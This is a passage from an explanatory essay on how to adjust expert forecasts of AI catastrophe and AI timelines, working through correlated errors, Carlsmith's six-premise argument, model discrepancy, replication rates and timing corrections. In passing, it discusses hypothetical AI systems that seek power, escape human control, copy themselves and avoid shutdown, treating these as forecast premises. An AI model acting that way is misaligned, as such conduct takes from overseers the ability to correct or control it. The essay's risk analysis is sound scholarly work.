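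People do not always give overlapping sources too much weight, however. In similar experiments, Hossain and Okui (2019) found that participants overvalued moderately or strongly correlated signals but undervalued weakly correlated ones. Their paper, *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, suggests this may happen because people also overestimate the precision of individual signals, which can offset the effect of ignoring the overlap.

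### Models that share their mistakes

Climate scientists have studied the effective number of forecasters more closely than most, because their projections come from collections of models built by different research groups. In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) compared how 24 leading models reproduced the climate of the twentieth century. They found by two methods that the effective number was much smaller than 24. Models from the same research centre resembled one another, but the similarities also extended across all the models. They concluded that the usual ways of interpreting such collections may produce overconfident predictions.

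*CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (2009) gives reasons why climate models may share errors. Research groups have shared methods and results for many years. They have also worked hard to tune their models to the past climate, so a good fit to the past is weak evidence that a model can predict the future. The paper concludes that the range of possible future climates is probably somewhat wider than the spread of the models' predictions.

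The choice of models can change a forecast noticeably. In *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021), a selection of 13 models gave a 72% chance that warming would exceed 2°C under a moderate-emissions scenario. With all 24 available models, the figure rose to 85%. The larger set included extra variants of models already in the selection, including the two with the strongest response to carbon dioxide on one measure, so some modelling choices were counted more than once.

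All the models in the 2009 paper show rising temperatures, but if they share an error, the true rise could as easily be larger than they predict as smaller. Allowing for shared errors therefore widens the range of possible warming in both directions, as it did for the space-debris experts. It does not justify multiplying the chance of warming by a fixed percentage.

AI models may overlap even more. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five language models vote on whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. Their votes had a correlation of about 0.52, so the five models were worth about 1.6 independent ones. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026), a panel of sixteen models judged fifteen cases with no single correct answer and was worth 1.69 voices on average. One model answering the same case repeatedly was worth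 1.43, so the other fifteen added little. This overlap matters for the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which publishes the median forecast of several leading AI models.

These figures may exaggerate the problem, because they measure how often the models agree rather than how often they make the same mistake. Five models that classified every piece of software correctly would always agree, and the calculation would count them as one model. Researchers need the right answers to measure how correlated the errors are, and nobody has those answers for extinction. Someone who suspects that worried AI researchers think alike therefore can't tell from their agreement alone whether they share a mistake or have all noticed the same danger.

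### Worried experts and sceptics

The errors of worried AI experts are probably correlated. Hubinger and Coxon worked at the same company. Many researchers have read the same arguments, and many chose the job because they were already worried. In the discussion where the commenter described deferring at a discount, one participant said that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI, and took this as a sign of social pressure. Another replied that there is stronger pressure elsewhere not to worry, because the idea of AI killing everyone sounds like science fiction.

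Sceptics share habits too. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters erred in the same direction, giving low probabilities to all four of the AI results that later happened. A former employee of a forecasting website said in another online discussion that the superforecasters they questioned often knew almost none of the arguments for danger and had little interest in them. Others in that discussion defended the superforecasters, arguing that AI risk also depends on regulation and on how quickly people adopt technology, and that nobody has a proven record on all of these.

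*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people worried about AI risk and eleven sceptics in April and May 2023. The worried participants were specialists whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Members of each group were therefore likely to share errors. If the correlation between members' errors was 0.6 within each group and the two groups' errors were unrelated, the 22 people were worth about three independent experts.

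The participants read, debated and made video calls for eight weeks, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's went from 25% to 20%, but three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

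The final medians differ by a factor of about 170. At least one group must be wrong by a factor of more than 12, because two medians that were each within a factor of 12 of the right figure could differ by a factor of no more than 144. Halving a 20% forecast is a small adjustment compared with an error of that size. Averaging the two medians gives about 10%, the figure in the running example, and averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 1.7%. Neither average matches the typical view in either group.

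The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The median pair of participants, one from each group, disagreed by 22.7 percentage points and expected the answer to narrow the gap to 21.48, a reduction of about 5%.

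Coherence partly explains why the figure is so small. By the consistency condition, a sceptic at 0.12% must expect their forecast to average 0.12% after the answer arrives. They may expect a dramatic finding to change their mind, but they must also think that finding is unlikely. A finding could still close more of the gap than either group expects if one group is badly wrong about how likely it is.

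The deeper disagreement was about how the world works. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Worried participants started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived, and they were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. When Jhrosenberg and colleagues asked how likely a wider set of very bad outcomes was over the next thousand years, the median was 40% among worried participants and 30% among sceptics.

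For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Jhrosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people would take such a change as a sign of new evidence. That is sensible for each person, but it makes the group's later agreement weaker evidence. If one respected researcher raises an estimate to 10% and twenty colleagues follow, someone who hears all 21 estimates learns little more than they would from the first alone.

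### Six steps that can fail together

Correlated errors also occur within a single expert's argument. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, published a draft report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, that breaks the risk by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The table shows the running product of Carlsmith's probabilities, both as he gave them and after a reader halves each one.

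| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product | Running product if every premise is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can feasibly build highly capable AI that plans and pursues goals | 65% | 65% | 32.5% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 2.6% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% | 0.8% |
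| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 0.17% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.08% |

Halving the final product gives 2.6%, which is 32 times the 0.08% from halving the probability of every premise. People could describe either calculation as assuming that Carlsmith is half right.

Halving the probability of every premise makes sense only for someone with six unrelated doubts, each strong enough to remove half of the remaining probability. It also means giving the last premise 47.5%, which implies that humanity's permanent loss of power probably wouldn't be a catastrophe. And the result depends on how Carlsmith divided the argument. Halving each step of the same argument would give 0.64% if the premises were combined in pairs to make three steps, and about 1 in 80,000 if there were twelve.

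Halving the product makes sense for someone who has one doubt, with an even chance of being right, that would defeat the whole argument. Most doubts affect only some of the premises. For example, a listener might suspect that AI systems won't develop lasting goals of their own, which would weaken the third, fourth and fifth premises together. The listener should calculate the product with and without the doubt, then average the two, weighted by how likely the doubt is to be right. If the doubt has an even chance of being right and would halve the probability of each of those premises, the product is 5.1% without it and 0.64% with it, and the average is 2.9%.

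A common cause can also make the probability of catastrophe higher than Carlsmith's. Suppose the listener thinks there is an even chance that AI systems will be hard to control. If they are, the third, fourth and fifth premises have probabilities of 70%, 90% and 70%. If they aren't, the probabilities are 10%, 40% and 10%. The averages are 40%, 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's. But multiplying the probabilities of all the premises gives 22% in the first case and 0.2% in the second, so the listener's probability of catastrophe is 11%, more than twice what multiplying the averages gives.

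The two answers differ because each true premise is evidence about the next. If safe systems turn out to be much harder to build, AI is probably hard to control, and the listener should raise the probability of the fourth premise from 65% to 84%. If the fourth is also true, the probability of the fifth should rise from 40% to 66%. Multiplying 65%, 80%, 40%, 84%, 66% and 95% gives the 11%.

Carlsmith's method is valid because it multiplies the probability of each premise given the earlier ones, which is correct however closely the premises are connected. But people may not be able to fully imagine the earlier premises being true and adjust the later probabilities far enough. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, argued that the method is biased towards low answers.

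In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying his estimate had risen to over 10%. A listener who had halved the original figure would have had to raise theirs from 2.6% to over 5%, and one who had halved the probability of every premise would have had to decide which premises had changed. A small change in a cause that several premises share can double the total. For example, raising the third, fourth and fifth premises from 40%, 65% and 40% to 50%, 82% and 50% takes the product from 5.1% to 10.1%.

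## Errors in the model behind the forecast

A *structural error* is an error in the model or assumptions behind a forecast, as opposed to noise in the numbers that go into it. Two people could disagree about all six of Carlsmith's percentages and still share his picture of AI as something that makes plans, seeks power and may escape human control. If that picture is wrong, adjusting the percentages one at a time won't fix the forecast. A flat discount of 20% or 50% won't fix it either, because the expert's figure depends on false assumptions. The listener needs a separate estimate that doesn't rely on them.

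### What happens if the argument fails

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a scientific report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's figure is only the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound, and arguments sometimes contain mistakes that nobody has noticed. If *X* is the catastrophe, *A* means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given", the rules of probability require

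P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose the argument looks very solid, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and the catastrophe would have a one-in-a-thousand chance if the argument were flawed. The reader's probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Someone who halved that figure because scientists are fallible would move in the wrong direction, to one in two billion.

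The same formula gave the earlier results for a listener who thinks the expert's whole model has an even chance of being right. The table repeats them in its middle row and adds a listener who trusts the model more and one who trusts it less:

| Chance that the expert's model is right | If it is wrong, catastrophe is impossible | If it is wrong, the chance is 1% | If it is wrong, the chance is 20% |
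|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 9.1% | 11% |
| 50% | 5% | 5.5% | 15% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 19% |

Only the first column of results is a flat discount, because it assumes that the world is safe whenever the expert is wrong.

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, extra uncertainty could lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it, but they argue that when a report gives an extremely low probability, almost any alternative is higher. Alternatives to the expert's 10% could be higher or lower, so their argument affects sceptics' estimates more than those of worried experts. The sceptics' median in the Forecasting Research Institute's study was 0.12%. If there is one chance in ten that the sceptics' model is wrong and the expert's 10% is right, the combined estimate is 1.1%, nine times the sceptics' figure. If there is instead one chance in ten that the expert is wrong and the sceptics are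 right, the expert's 10% falls only to 9%.

For the same reason, strong doubt about an alarming argument may not matter much. Ord and colleagues point out that their paper could be mistaken. Even with a 90% chance that readers should take such reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk would still rise to about one in ten million, because the average depends mostly on the larger estimate.

A second argument can reduce the effect of a flaw in the first if the two rest on different assumptions. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would vanish almost at once. If those theories are wrong, cosmic rays hitting the Earth should already have made dangerous black holes, unless black holes can quickly shed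 their electric charge, which physicists think they can't. Even if they can, black holes able to destroy the Earth would have destroyed dense stars much faster than astronomers observe.

An expert can also have more than one argument for danger. Suppose two unrelated arguments each have an even chance of being sound, and either alone would justify a forecast of 10%. The chance that at least one is sound is 75%, so the listener's estimate should be at least 7.5%.

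### Where arguments break

The formula needs a value for P(*A*), which Ord and colleagues try to estimate from rates of scientific error. Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about six papers in 100,000, but one statistical estimate is that they would have retracted between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal had received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retraction rates are a lower limit on the share of papers that are flawed, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though they have strong reasons to be careful.

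Small chances of error add up in a long argument. The safety case for an earlier American collider put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year, based on an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one, which is far higher than the reported risk. Two researchers found a flaw in the argument after the collider had been running for five years. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but anyone alive to check would have found the Earth intact, however dangerous the laws of physics were.

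Ord and colleagues separate three places where an argument can fail: the theory, the model that applies the theory to a particular case, and the calculation. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The physicists understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin's mistake was in the theory. He calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody then knew that radioactive decay was producing more heat. The true age is about 4.5 billion years, so a contemporary who allowed for an error of a factor of two would have been almost as wrong as Kelvin.

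A listener can use the same division to explain a figure like "half". If there is a 70% chance that the expert's general theory of AI is adequate, a 75% chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, and a 95% chance that the arithmetic is right, the argument has about a 50% chance of being sound. In forecasts of extinction, most of the doubt concerns the theory, and AI researchers have no record of retractions or dosing errors to help them estimate that doubt.

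### Averaging over rival models

The formula lumps together every way of being wrong. *Bayesian model averaging*, which David Draper, Jennifer Hoeting and other statisticians developed in the 1990s, instead uses a set of specific alternative models. The listener gives each model a prior probability, raises or lowers it according to how well the model predicted what has happened since, and then averages the models' forecasts, weighted by the updated probabilities.

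Suppose catastrophe has a 10% chance under the expert's model and a 1% chance under a rival model, and a listener considers the two models equally likely to be right. The listener's forecast is then the average, 5.5%. If an event occurs that was 60% likely under the expert's model and 20% likely under the rival, the odds become three to one in favor of the expert's model, and the listener's forecast rises to 7.75%. A second such event would raise it to 9.1%. The listener's discount on the expert's forecast would then have fallen from 45% to 9%, though the expert had said nothing new. A listener who fixed the discount in advance would be ignoring this evidence.

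The method works well if one of the candidates is close to the truth. If they are all wrong, it puts nearly all the weight on the least bad one, because the weights have to add up to 100% and none is set aside for "something else". In the 2022 tournament, for example, the experts' probabilities for the four AI results described earlier were 2.2 to 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If we treat the two groups as rival models, start at even odds, and count the four results as independent (which overstates the evidence, because they share a cause), the weight on the experts rises to over 98%. Someone relying on the method would then be nearly certain of the experts' model, even though the experts had thought these results only about 25% likely on average.

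Roussos (2020) has similar doubts in *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty*, a thesis on how officials should respond when experts disagree. He cautiously recommends averaging when human experts disagree, but has enough doubts about averaging a collection of hurricane models used by insurers that he instead asks how to make decisions with them. In the approach he adopts, the confidence a decision requires depends on the stakes. A minor decision may rely on the most trusted forecasts, while a major one has to be acceptable under a wider set of them.

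### A term for what the model leaves out

Engineers and climate scientists have another way to admit that a model is wrong, which is to add the error to the equation. If *y* is the real quantity and *f* is the model's output with the best possible inputs, then

*y* = *f* + *d*

where *d* is the *model discrepancy*, the gap that would remain even if all the inputs were right. mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, part of the documentation for a piece of statistical software, describes how to estimate *d* when there are too few observations to measure it. A scientist who knows the model lists its main defects, separating them as far as possible into unrelated ones, and estimates how much difference repairing each would make. A scientist who won't commit to exact numbers can give ranges.

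The expert whose 10% comes from a bell-shaped forecast of how fast AI will improve, with catastrophe following above a certain speed, could do the same. The expert might name three unrelated defects, perhaps that the model ignores chip shortages, new training methods, and the time companies take to adopt new tools. If the expert thinks repairing them would typically move the forecast speed by 1, 0.8 and 0.6 standard deviations of the original forecast, in either direction, the total standard deviation rises to about 1.7 times the original, and the chance of exceeding the danger speed rises from 10% to 23%.

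Admitting that the model is defective has more than doubled the estimated risk. A listener who makes the same admission and still ends up at 5% would have to believe that the model's central forecast is too high by nearly 1.6 of its own standard deviations. That is a specific claim about AI progress, and anyone who makes it should be able to say which defect causes the error.

A discrepancy term is limited because people can list only the defects they know about. Kelvin, for example, could not have listed radioactivity. To allow for unknown defects, people must judge how often such models fail outright, so they still have to estimate P(*A*).

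### Findings that shrink by half on average

In one field, social science, "the experts are half right" is close to a measured fact. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues repeated 21 experiments from the two journals, with samples about five times as large as the originals on average. The new effects averaged about half the size of the published ones.

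Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 published experiments and found effects about half the original size on average, but halving every published effect would have been wrong for most of them. Thirteen of the findings held up, meaning that the repeat produced a statistically significant effect in the same direction, and Camerer and colleagues report that these kept 74% of their original size on average. Thirteen findings at 74% and eight at zero would average 46%, so the eight failures must have contributed very little to the overall average. In the study's supplementary notes, they illustrate the problem with an earlier project that also found an average of one half. If half of the original findings in that project were false, with a true effect of zero, the average would imply that the true ones weren't exaggerated at all.

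The pattern has recurred. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated 26 online experiments and found effects that averaged 45% of the original size. The average was 69.5% for the 14 experiments that replicated and 3.2% for the 12 that didn't. The largest project so far, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), covered 164 papers from 54 journals. About half replicated, and the median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

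Researchers could often predict which findings would replicate. Scientists betting on the 21 experiments correctly predicted 18 of the outcomes, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018). Suppose each true effect was either 74% of the reported size or zero. A reader who halved all 21 reported effects would have an average squared error of 0.13. A reader who followed the betting, keeping 74% of each effect the bettors favoured and none of the rest, would have an error of 0.08, even with the three wrong predictions. Bettors did less well on the online experiments, where 10 of their 12 favourites replicated but so did 4 of the 12 they rated lowest.

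The average is still useful for decisions that rely on all the findings. A foundation that planned to spend the same amount on a programme based on each of the 21 findings could sensibly expect about half of the total benefit the papers promised, because its errors on individual findings would cancel out. A forecast of extinction is more like a single finding, which will turn out to be largely real or largely false. It also can't be tested by repeating an experiment, so nobody could settle bets on it that way.

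### One wrong input

A forecast can miss badly even when the model behind it is sound. In 1988 the NASA climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues published three projections of global warming, and they thought the middle one, Scenario B, the most plausible. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues found that Scenario B overestimated the warming that followed by about 54%.

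A climate projection combines a guess about how much greenhouse gas people will emit with a calculation of how the climate will respond. The guess determines the *forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance that drives warming. In Scenario B, forcing grew 27% faster than it did in reality, mainly because Hansen's team expected too much methane and too many halocarbons, the family of gases that includes those that damaged the ozone layer. Hausfather and colleagues compared warming per unit of forcing, and on that measure Scenario B was consistent with the observations. Scenario B projected 1.54 times the observed warming, and dividing that by 1.27 leaves a gap of about a fifth, which is within the uncertainty. Someone who learns corrections from past errors would conclude that the model overestimates warming and cut its next projection by about 35%, even though part of the error came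 from the emissions guess.

A 35% cut would therefore have made the sound part of the model wrong to make up for a bad guess about emissions. Anyone who had fed in the right emissions and then applied the cut would have expected too little warming. Of the study's 17 projections, published between 1970 and 2001, 10 matched observed temperatures, and 14 were consistent with them after Hausfather and colleagues allowed for differences between projected and actual forcing.

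A flawed model can also produce an accurate forecast. Several models from the 1970s projected too much warming for a given amount of forcing because they assumed that the atmosphere adjusts immediately and ignored the heat that the oceans take up. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, so their forcing was too low. The two mistakes roughly cancelled and the temperatures came out about right, so checking the temperatures alone would not have revealed either mistake.

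An expert's 10% can have the same two parts. Suppose it is the product of a 50% chance that people build superintelligence within ten years and a 20% chance that it then destroys them. A critic persuades the listener that the first figure should be 25%. The overall risk is now 5%, so halving the forecast gives the right answer. But if people do build superintelligence, the chance that it destroys them is still 20%. A listener who remembers only to halve the expert's figures will put it at 10%.

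### Two models of AI

The most active disagreement about AI risk is over which model to use. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, and opposes treating it as a separate species that might become superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the use of extinction probabilities in policy.

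Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) restate the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, as they launch a research organisation to study it. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast people and organisations can change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than capability will. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They contrast this view with *technological determinism*, the belief that superintelligence will overcome such obstacles, which they say many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics share.

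The two models also differ on research. Many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will automate AI research and so improve itself. Kapoor and colleagues say they take this possibility seriously. They accept that AI has advanced rapidly on tasks where success is easy to check, but see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. In their first test of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly, and at the current pace of improvement the results of any single round will soon be out of date.

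Suppose a listener gives each model an even chance of being right, with a 10% risk of catastrophe within ten years under the superintelligence model and none under the other. The average is 5%, which neither side believes. It is half the risk if the first model is right and too high if the second is. The zero is the listener's own assumption. Kapoor and colleagues give no such figure and recommend a broad set of defences against AI risks, including alignment, so halving the expert's forecast assumes more safety than these critics claim.

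For some decisions, the average probability is still enough. The precaution with the 2% threshold costs 1 unit and removes a quarter of the risk of losing 200. Taking it gains 4 units if the superintelligence model is right and loses 1 if the other model is right. The average gain is 1.5 units, which is also what the listener would calculate from a 5% risk. The two figures match because the expected benefit is proportional to the probability, and the precaution's effectiveness and the size of the loss are the same under both models.

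Multiplying averages fails when a precaution works under only one of the models. Suppose a licensing board that takes two years to examine each new system would prevent 40% of catastrophes if AI changes society slowly, and none if superintelligence arrives quickly. Its average effectiveness is 20%. Multiplying a 5% risk by a loss of 200 and an effectiveness of 20% gives a benefit of 2 units, so a board that costs 1 unit seems worthwhile. In fact the board would prevent nothing, because it works only if AI changes society slowly, and in that case there is no catastrophe to prevent. Now suppose a research programme on controlling superintelligence would prevent 40% of catastrophes if superintelligence arrives quickly, and none if AI changes society slowly. The multiplication again gives 2 units, but the true benefit is 4, which would justify a cost of 3 that the average seems to rule out. The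 error is the same as with Carlsmith's premises, because one underlying fact affects both of the numbers being multiplied.

The average also leaves out anything that only one model predicts. Kapoor and colleagues call society's resilience the most neglected defence and want to study the harms of AI's spread, including disruption to the labour market. A measure that helps people through that disruption may deserve support whether the chance of extinction is 5% or zero.

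A listener who keeps only the halved number, 5%, also can't update it on news without redoing the whole argument. Suppose the chance that AI agents will pass the research test within two years is 80% under the superintelligence model and 40% under the other model. If the agents pass, the odds become two to one for the superintelligence model, and the listener's credence should rise from 5% to 6.7%. If they fail, the odds become three to one against it, and the credence should fall to 2.5%.

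## Errors of timing

An expert can be right about what will happen and wrong about when. Someone might otherwise accept an expert's reasoning about AI but think companies will build each generation of systems more slowly than the expert expects. Taking a percentage off the expert's probability is a poor way to correct this *timing error*, because that person doesn't think the event is any less likely to happen eventually.

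### Three corrections to one forecast

A forecast with dates is a curve that gives, for each date, the probability that the event will have happened by then, so it can't fall as the dates get later.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 an expert gives AI a 50% chance of being able to do nearly all office work by the end of 2030 and a 90% chance by the end of 2035. Assume the expert spreads the probability evenly between those dates and puts the remaining 10% after 2035. A listener who thinks the expert is half right could change this forecast in at least three ways.

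Halving the probabilities gives 25% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. The halved probability can never pass 50%, so the listener must put at least half of their probability on the event coming later than the expert thinks possible, or never coming. Someone who only thinks that AI companies will be slow has no reason to believe that.

Halving the pace means everything takes twice as long, counting from now. The four years to the end of 2030 become eight, so the listener reaches 50% at the end of 2034. The nine years to the end of 2035 become eighteen, so the listener reaches 90% at the end of 2044.

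A fixed delay moves every date by the same amount. If a shortage of electricity holds up the whole industry for four years, the listener's probability again reaches 50% at the end of 2034, but it reaches 90% at the end of 2039, five years sooner than at half the pace.

| Correction to the forecast | By end of 2030 | By end of 2032 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2044 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 66% | 90% | over 90% |
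| Halve the probabilities | 25% | 33% | 45% | 45–50% |
| Halve the pace | 25% | 37.5% | 54% | 90% |
| Delay every date by four years | 0% | 25% | 58% | over 90% |

Halving the probabilities and halving the pace give the same figures for every date up to the end of 2030. A listener therefore can't use events before then to determine which correction is right, although the two give very different forecasts for the 2040s.

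The choice matters most for slow precautions. Suppose AI that automates office work would do 200 units of damage to a country that isn't ready for it, and a national retraining scheme would prevent a quarter of that. The scheme takes six years to set up, so if a government starts at the end of 2026, it will be ready at the end of 2032. If the AI arrives first, the scheme is useless. The table gives the chance that the AI arrives after the scheme is ready, and the chance that it arrives after a simpler measure that takes one year is ready. The halved curve leaves out half of the probability, which the table counts as "never".

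| Correction to the forecast | One-year measure is ready in time and needed | Six-year scheme is ready in time and needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 34% |
| Halve the probabilities | 44% | 17% |
| Halve the pace | 94% | 62.5% |
| Delay every date by four years | 100% | 75% |

A change in timing makes little difference to the one-year measure. Halving the probabilities halves the chance that the six-year scheme will be useful, while halving the pace nearly doubles that chance. If the scheme costs 10 units, it breaks even at a 20% chance of being useful. The expert would build it and so would someone who expects half the pace, but someone who halved the probabilities would refuse. If it costs 25 units, it breaks even at 50%. The expert would then refuse, thinking the AI will probably arrive too soon, but someone who expects half the pace should still build it.

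So a person who thinks the experts' dates are too early can have a stronger reason than the experts to begin slow preparations. Longer timelines also aren't a good reason to delay starting. Waiting a year lowers the scheme's chance of being useful by 8 percentage points on the expert's curve and by 12.5 points on the curve with a four-year delay. But a longer wait for the event makes some precautions worse value. One that costs 1 unit a year until the event arrives will cost about twice as much if the event takes twice as long.

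### When the deadline moves

People also change forecasts unintentionally by changing the deadline. Shendruk did this by moving the deadline of Hubinger's ten-year forecast to 2030. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, or about 4% by the end of 2030. The restatement therefore more than doubled the forecast for that date. A sceptical reader who then halved the restated figure would arrive at 5%, still slightly above what Hubinger's own forecast implies.

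The 4% depends on the risk being spread evenly over time, which Hubinger never said. The chance by 2030 could be close to zero if the danger starts after that, or close to the full 10% if the next few years are the most dangerous. A listener who needs a figure for 2030 has to ask the expert for one.

The same problem is easy to miss in lists of p(doom) figures, which put forecasts with different deadlines side by side. Hinton's 10% within 20 years is equivalent to about 5% within ten if the risk is spread evenly, so a listener who halves Hubinger's forecast gets Hinton's. The extinction-risk specialists in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 4.75% by 2100. That is about half of Hubinger's 10%, but spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, it comes to about 0.6% per decade, a sixteenth of Hubinger's figure.

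The probability of an event by a fixed deadline should also fall as time passes without it. If an expert in 2026 gave a 10% chance by 2036, with the risk spread evenly over the decade, and nothing has happened by 2031, the expert should then give about 5%. Someone who still quotes 10% in 2031 has in effect moved the deadline to 2041.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues have measured their own timing error more carefully than most forecasters. Their *AI 2027* (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over coding at the leading company around the start of 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. They later explained in a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

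Both can be true of one forecast, because the curve can rise fastest in 2027 and still take years to reach 50%. Real forecasts often have this shape. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published their curves for when an *automated coder* will arrive, meaning an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for it. The forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

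| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's forecast takes two and a half years to go from 10% to 50%, then another 40 to reach 90%. Quoting only the median omits most of that information. Doubling the time until each of Lifland's dates would move the 90% point to about 2115, which is far more doubt than someone who finds the median a little early would mean to express.

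The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, compared it with events in early 2026. For each numerical prediction, the group calculated the actual pace of change as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. Overall, it was about 65%.

That percentage depends on the averaging method. The mean of the individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%. But 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged by category to avoid giving it so much weight. Progress also varied by category. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead of the story, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, while its valuation was well behind. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace on the graph it had originally shared, which contained an error.

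One of the lowest scores was for how much AI speeds up companies' own software research, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, before the story began. Replying to a critic on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the group said they had changed their mind about the level, not the rate. A wrong starting level sets a forecast back by a fixed amount, and treating it as a slow pace would also stretch the time to every later date.

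In the story, 21 months pass between publication in April 2025 and the automation of coding in January 2027. At 65% of the pace this takes about 32 months, which moves it to the end of 2027. The 33 months to superintelligence become 51, which moves it to mid-2029. But the group didn't trust these dates, because it expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. Allowing for that slowdown moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By August the estimated pace had risen to between 70% and 90%. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo calculates that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

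The forecasters moved their own dates later, then earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put their median for full coding automation three to five years later than it had been in April, mostly because they had improved how they modelled AI's contribution to AI research. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was then late 2029. In April 2026 he moved it to mid-2028, partly because AI had been getting better at long coding tasks faster than the forecasters had assumed (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By August it was November 2027.

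When *AI 2027* came out, the group's model gave a median of December 2028 for a slightly more demanding coding milestone. Lifland added over a year to correct for unknown flaws in the model, giving 2030. In August 2026, Lifland thought 2030 looked like the better date and was glad to have made the change. Three months later, Lifland and the others were forecasting 2027 for a harder milestone, an AI that could replace human researchers altogether.

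Sceptics moved in the same direction. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, says that fully automating AI research before 2028 would mostly require a large, trend-breaking breakthrough. The group's later post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, corrects part of the reasoning. Its author had expected that, when results were easy and cheap to check, AI could manage software tasks about four times as long as it could on METR's tests. The figure now seemed to be about 20 times, and the author expected faster progress as a result.

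### Half of entry-level jobs in one to five years

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That window runs from May 2026 to May 2030.

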